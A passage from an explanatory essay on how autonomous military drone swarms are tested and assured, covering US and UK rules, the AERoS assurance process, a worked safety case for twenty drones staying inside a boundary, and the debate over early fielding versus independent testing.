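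The next deadline is October 1, 2027, when a new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its initial operating capability. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the early milestones from a memo of November 30. These milestones cover guidance for the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None is specifically about testing, although the guidance might cover it.

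The Pentagon's independent test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has been shrinking over the same period. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, this office approves operational test plans for major programs and others it oversees, and decides when a change calls for further tests. If the office is too small to check the services' testing, the duty to test remains, but the services have more freedom to judge their own work.

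On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, apparently without a published revision. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update, and that version still seems to be the current public text. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the definitions needed updating but not replacing.

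The White House memorandum requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It calls for standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which an operator can't do once a swarm loses its radio links. Designers would therefore have to build the corrective action into the drones, and testers would have to show that it works without outside help.

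A Senate committee has proposed stricter rules in its draft of the 2027 defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and require methods for people to intervene or end an operation. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which would be valuable for swarms, especially if it included how many flights went well. Another provision calls for fail-safes that enable manual control, which is a poor fit for a swarm too large for one person to fly by hand. A command to land the whole swarm would be more realistic.

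### Britain's rules and weapons law

Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It sets out how teams across the ministry should apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which is reliability. It covers military AI in general, not just weapons, so it includes unarmed reconnaissance swarms that use AI. But testers still need a measure and a limit for a principle such as reliability before they can test a swarm against it.

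British military equipment also needs a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The burden of proof is on the people who want to use the equipment. They must explain how test results, such as fifty successful flights, support a claim about its safety, whereas a test report can list those results without explanation.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. Lawyers can't judge a weapon properly without knowing how it will behave in its expected use. If a swarm's behavior changes between ten drones and fifty, a review based on tests with ten is incomplete. International talks have so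 far produced no agreed test for lethal autonomous weapons and, the Congressional Research Service notes, no agreed definition of them.

### Requirements that don't divide

Engineers often draw development as a letter V. Down the left side, they divide the requirements for the whole system into requirements for its parts. Up the right side, they test the parts, assemble them and test the whole. Dividing requirements this way works well for weight. If an aircraft can weigh at most 100 kilograms, engineers can allot 40 to the wings and 60 to everything else, and the aircraft will meet its limit if the parts meet theirs.

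Developers have no similar way to divide the requirement "the swarm must not split" among fifty drones. They could require each drone to keep at least four neighbors in radio range, but in the earlier ten-drone example every drone still had four neighbors after the group split in two. Developers usually have to propose rules, watch what the group does, and then change the rules or the requirement. In the V, they would see how the group behaves only near the end, when changes cost the most.

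AERoS, the process that Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrated with a cloakroom swarm, starts from the group's behavior. It adapts a method for assuring machine learning and has six stages:

1. Set the scope. The team describes the swarm, its surroundings and the group behavior that the argument will cover.
2. Write safety requirements for the group, with measures and limits. In the cloakroom, one such requirement limited the share of robots that could be standing still.
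3. Plan the data. The team decides which data it will use to develop the behavior, which to test it along the way, and which to keep back for verification.
4. Produce the behavior. Designers write or train the rules for individual robots, run the group, and adjust the rules until the group meets its requirements.
5. Verify the behavior with the data they kept back, using simulation, mathematical proof or physical trials.
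6. Deploy the rules on the real robots and check that the requirements still hold in the place where the swarm will work.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the written argument, and after a failure the team returns to an earlier stage. For example, if the robots keep blocking each other in stage 4, designers may need to add a requirement that nobody thought of in stage 2.

The process doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. It also can't make up for evidence that isn't independent, such as when a team uses the same simulator to develop and verify a swarm.

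### Twenty drones and a boundary

An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a claim into steps and gives the evidence for each. In an invented example, twenty reconnaissance quadcopters search a square with sides of 2 kilometers. The claim is that on at least 95% of flights in which all their radio links fail, every drone stays inside the square until it has landed. The operating envelope is wind of up to 10 meters per second, one fixed software version, and working satellite positioning.

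| Step in the argument | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every drone has the correct boundary | Automatic comparison of the files on all 20 drones before takeoff | Strong |
| 2. Each drone knows its position to within 5 meters | Flight logs compared with independent tracking | Strong in open sky, missing under jamming |
| 3. Each drone can stop before the boundary | Calculation, timing tests on the bench, and flights in wind | Strong up to the wind limit |
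| 4. No other rule overrides the boundary | Model checking of the drone's modes, and a directed search in simulation | Moderate |
| 5. All 20 can turn back at once without knocking each other out of the area | Flights in which testers cut every link | Moderate, because there are few flights |
| 6. Every drone lands before its battery runs out | Cold-weather tests of batteries from several production batches | Moderate, until the supplier changes |

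Step 3 is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Suppose the drones fly at up to 12 meters per second over the ground and check their position every half second. A drone can travel 6 meters before it notices it has reached its braking line. Braking at 2 meters per second squared takes another 36 meters, and the position may be wrong by 5 meters. The total is 47 meters, so a braking line 60 meters inside the boundary leaves 13 meters to spare. If a strong tailwind pushed the drones to 18 meters per second, they would need 95 meters and could cross the boundary. The claim therefore needs a wind limit, and somebody has to measure the wind at the drones' height.

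Step 4 covers how the drones use old information. When the links fail, a drone still has its neighbors' last reported positions. If its software still avoids a neighbor that left ten seconds ago, the drone may steer toward the boundary unnecessarily. Model checking can show that the "stay inside" mode always takes priority in the program, but simulation and flights are needed to show that the drone then has enough control to stay inside.

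Step 5 needs a plan that works without messages. Each drone could return at its own altitude, 5 meters from the next, so 20 drones would span 95 meters of height. This helps only if altitude errors are well below 5 meters, and the drones still have to land in separate places. A test with one drone would not show whether this step works.

Even strong evidence for every step may not be enough to support the overall claim. If each of the six steps holds on 99% of flights, all six are guaranteed to hold together on only 94%, just short of the required 95%. Testers must therefore also fly the whole swarm. If they cut the links at random moments on 59 flights and no drone leaves the boundary, the results would support the claim at 95% confidence. At two flights a day, this takes 30 working days, during which nobody may change the software.

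The second step is the weakest, because the drones need satellite positioning when an enemy is most likely to block it. Hills, distance or an overloaded channel can cut radio links without affecting positioning, and the case covers those situations well. But an enemy who jams the links will often jam satellite signals too, so the commander could be without support during an attack even if all 59 clean flights were genuine.

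One remedy is to have each drone descend as soon as it loses its position. From a height of 60 meters, a descent at 3 meters per second takes 20 seconds. At up to 12 meters per second, the drone could travel 240 meters in that time. Moving the braking line 300 meters inside the boundary would cover this, with a few seconds for the drone to detect the loss. But the area inside that line is only 49% of the square, compared with 88% for a 60-meter margin. The commander would give up nearly half of the search area for a claim that holds under jamming. The claim would still fail under spoofing, because a drone that receives a false position would not detect a loss and so would not descend.

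Writing the argument down makes this choice visible only if somebody looks for the weak step. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in 2009 the official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had mostly assumed it was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. People could easily make the same mistake with a swarm that has a long list of successful demonstrations. A sensible precaution is to have someone outside the program look for flaws in the argument, and to list the unanswered objections next to the evidence.

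### Learning in use or testing first

Advocates of early fielding think that long testing does harm that safety arguments ignore. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement and the United States can't match that rate by deliberating. The war in Ukraine supports part of this argument. Fiber-optic drones spread in months, so a swarm tested for three years could arrive well tested against tactics the opponent no longer uses. Early use also costs less when the drones are expendable.

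The argument about Russia is less solid than it sounds. CSIS describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, but says elsewhere in the paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone. CSIS also recommends experiments in American training exercises, with analysis after each mission of how the systems behave and where they fail, which is more cautious than sending untested swarms into combat.

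Supporters of independent testing can accept nearly all of that. They can ask for continuous testing rather than defend one long test that ends on the day of release. Someone outside the program would repeat a fixed set of trials after every change, add new attacks as the enemy invents them, and keep the authority to report that a swarm has become worse. The binding rules already contain parts of this, including tests after changes and monitoring after release.

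People mainly disagree about who should judge the evidence, and whether units may use a swarm while testers are still collecting it. Builders and commanders know the system best and feel the effects of delay most directly, but they also have reasons to see a failure as a minor problem that the next version will fix. An independent office has less to lose from bad news, but it can be slow and may demand trials that no longer resemble the war.

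How much a force learns from early use depends heavily on reporting. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of swarm missions. Units that fly 200 missions a month will encounter it about 24 times a year, while a test range with 500 flights a year will encounter it about 5 times. But if units recognize and report only one failure in five, that advantage disappears. The reporting rate may be even lower for one-way drones that leave no logs.

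Early use is therefore easiest to defend when unarmed swarms fly over empty ground, send back enough data for a failure to be recognized, and are monitored by an outside office that counts flights as well as accidents. It is much harder to defend for armed swarms near civilians, where a fault may be discovered only after it kills someone. Current American rules only partly follow this division. They reasonably leave unarmed swarms out of the main directive, but they also let an armed swarm avoid senior review if an operator picks the targets, even when little is known about how the drones will behave as a group.
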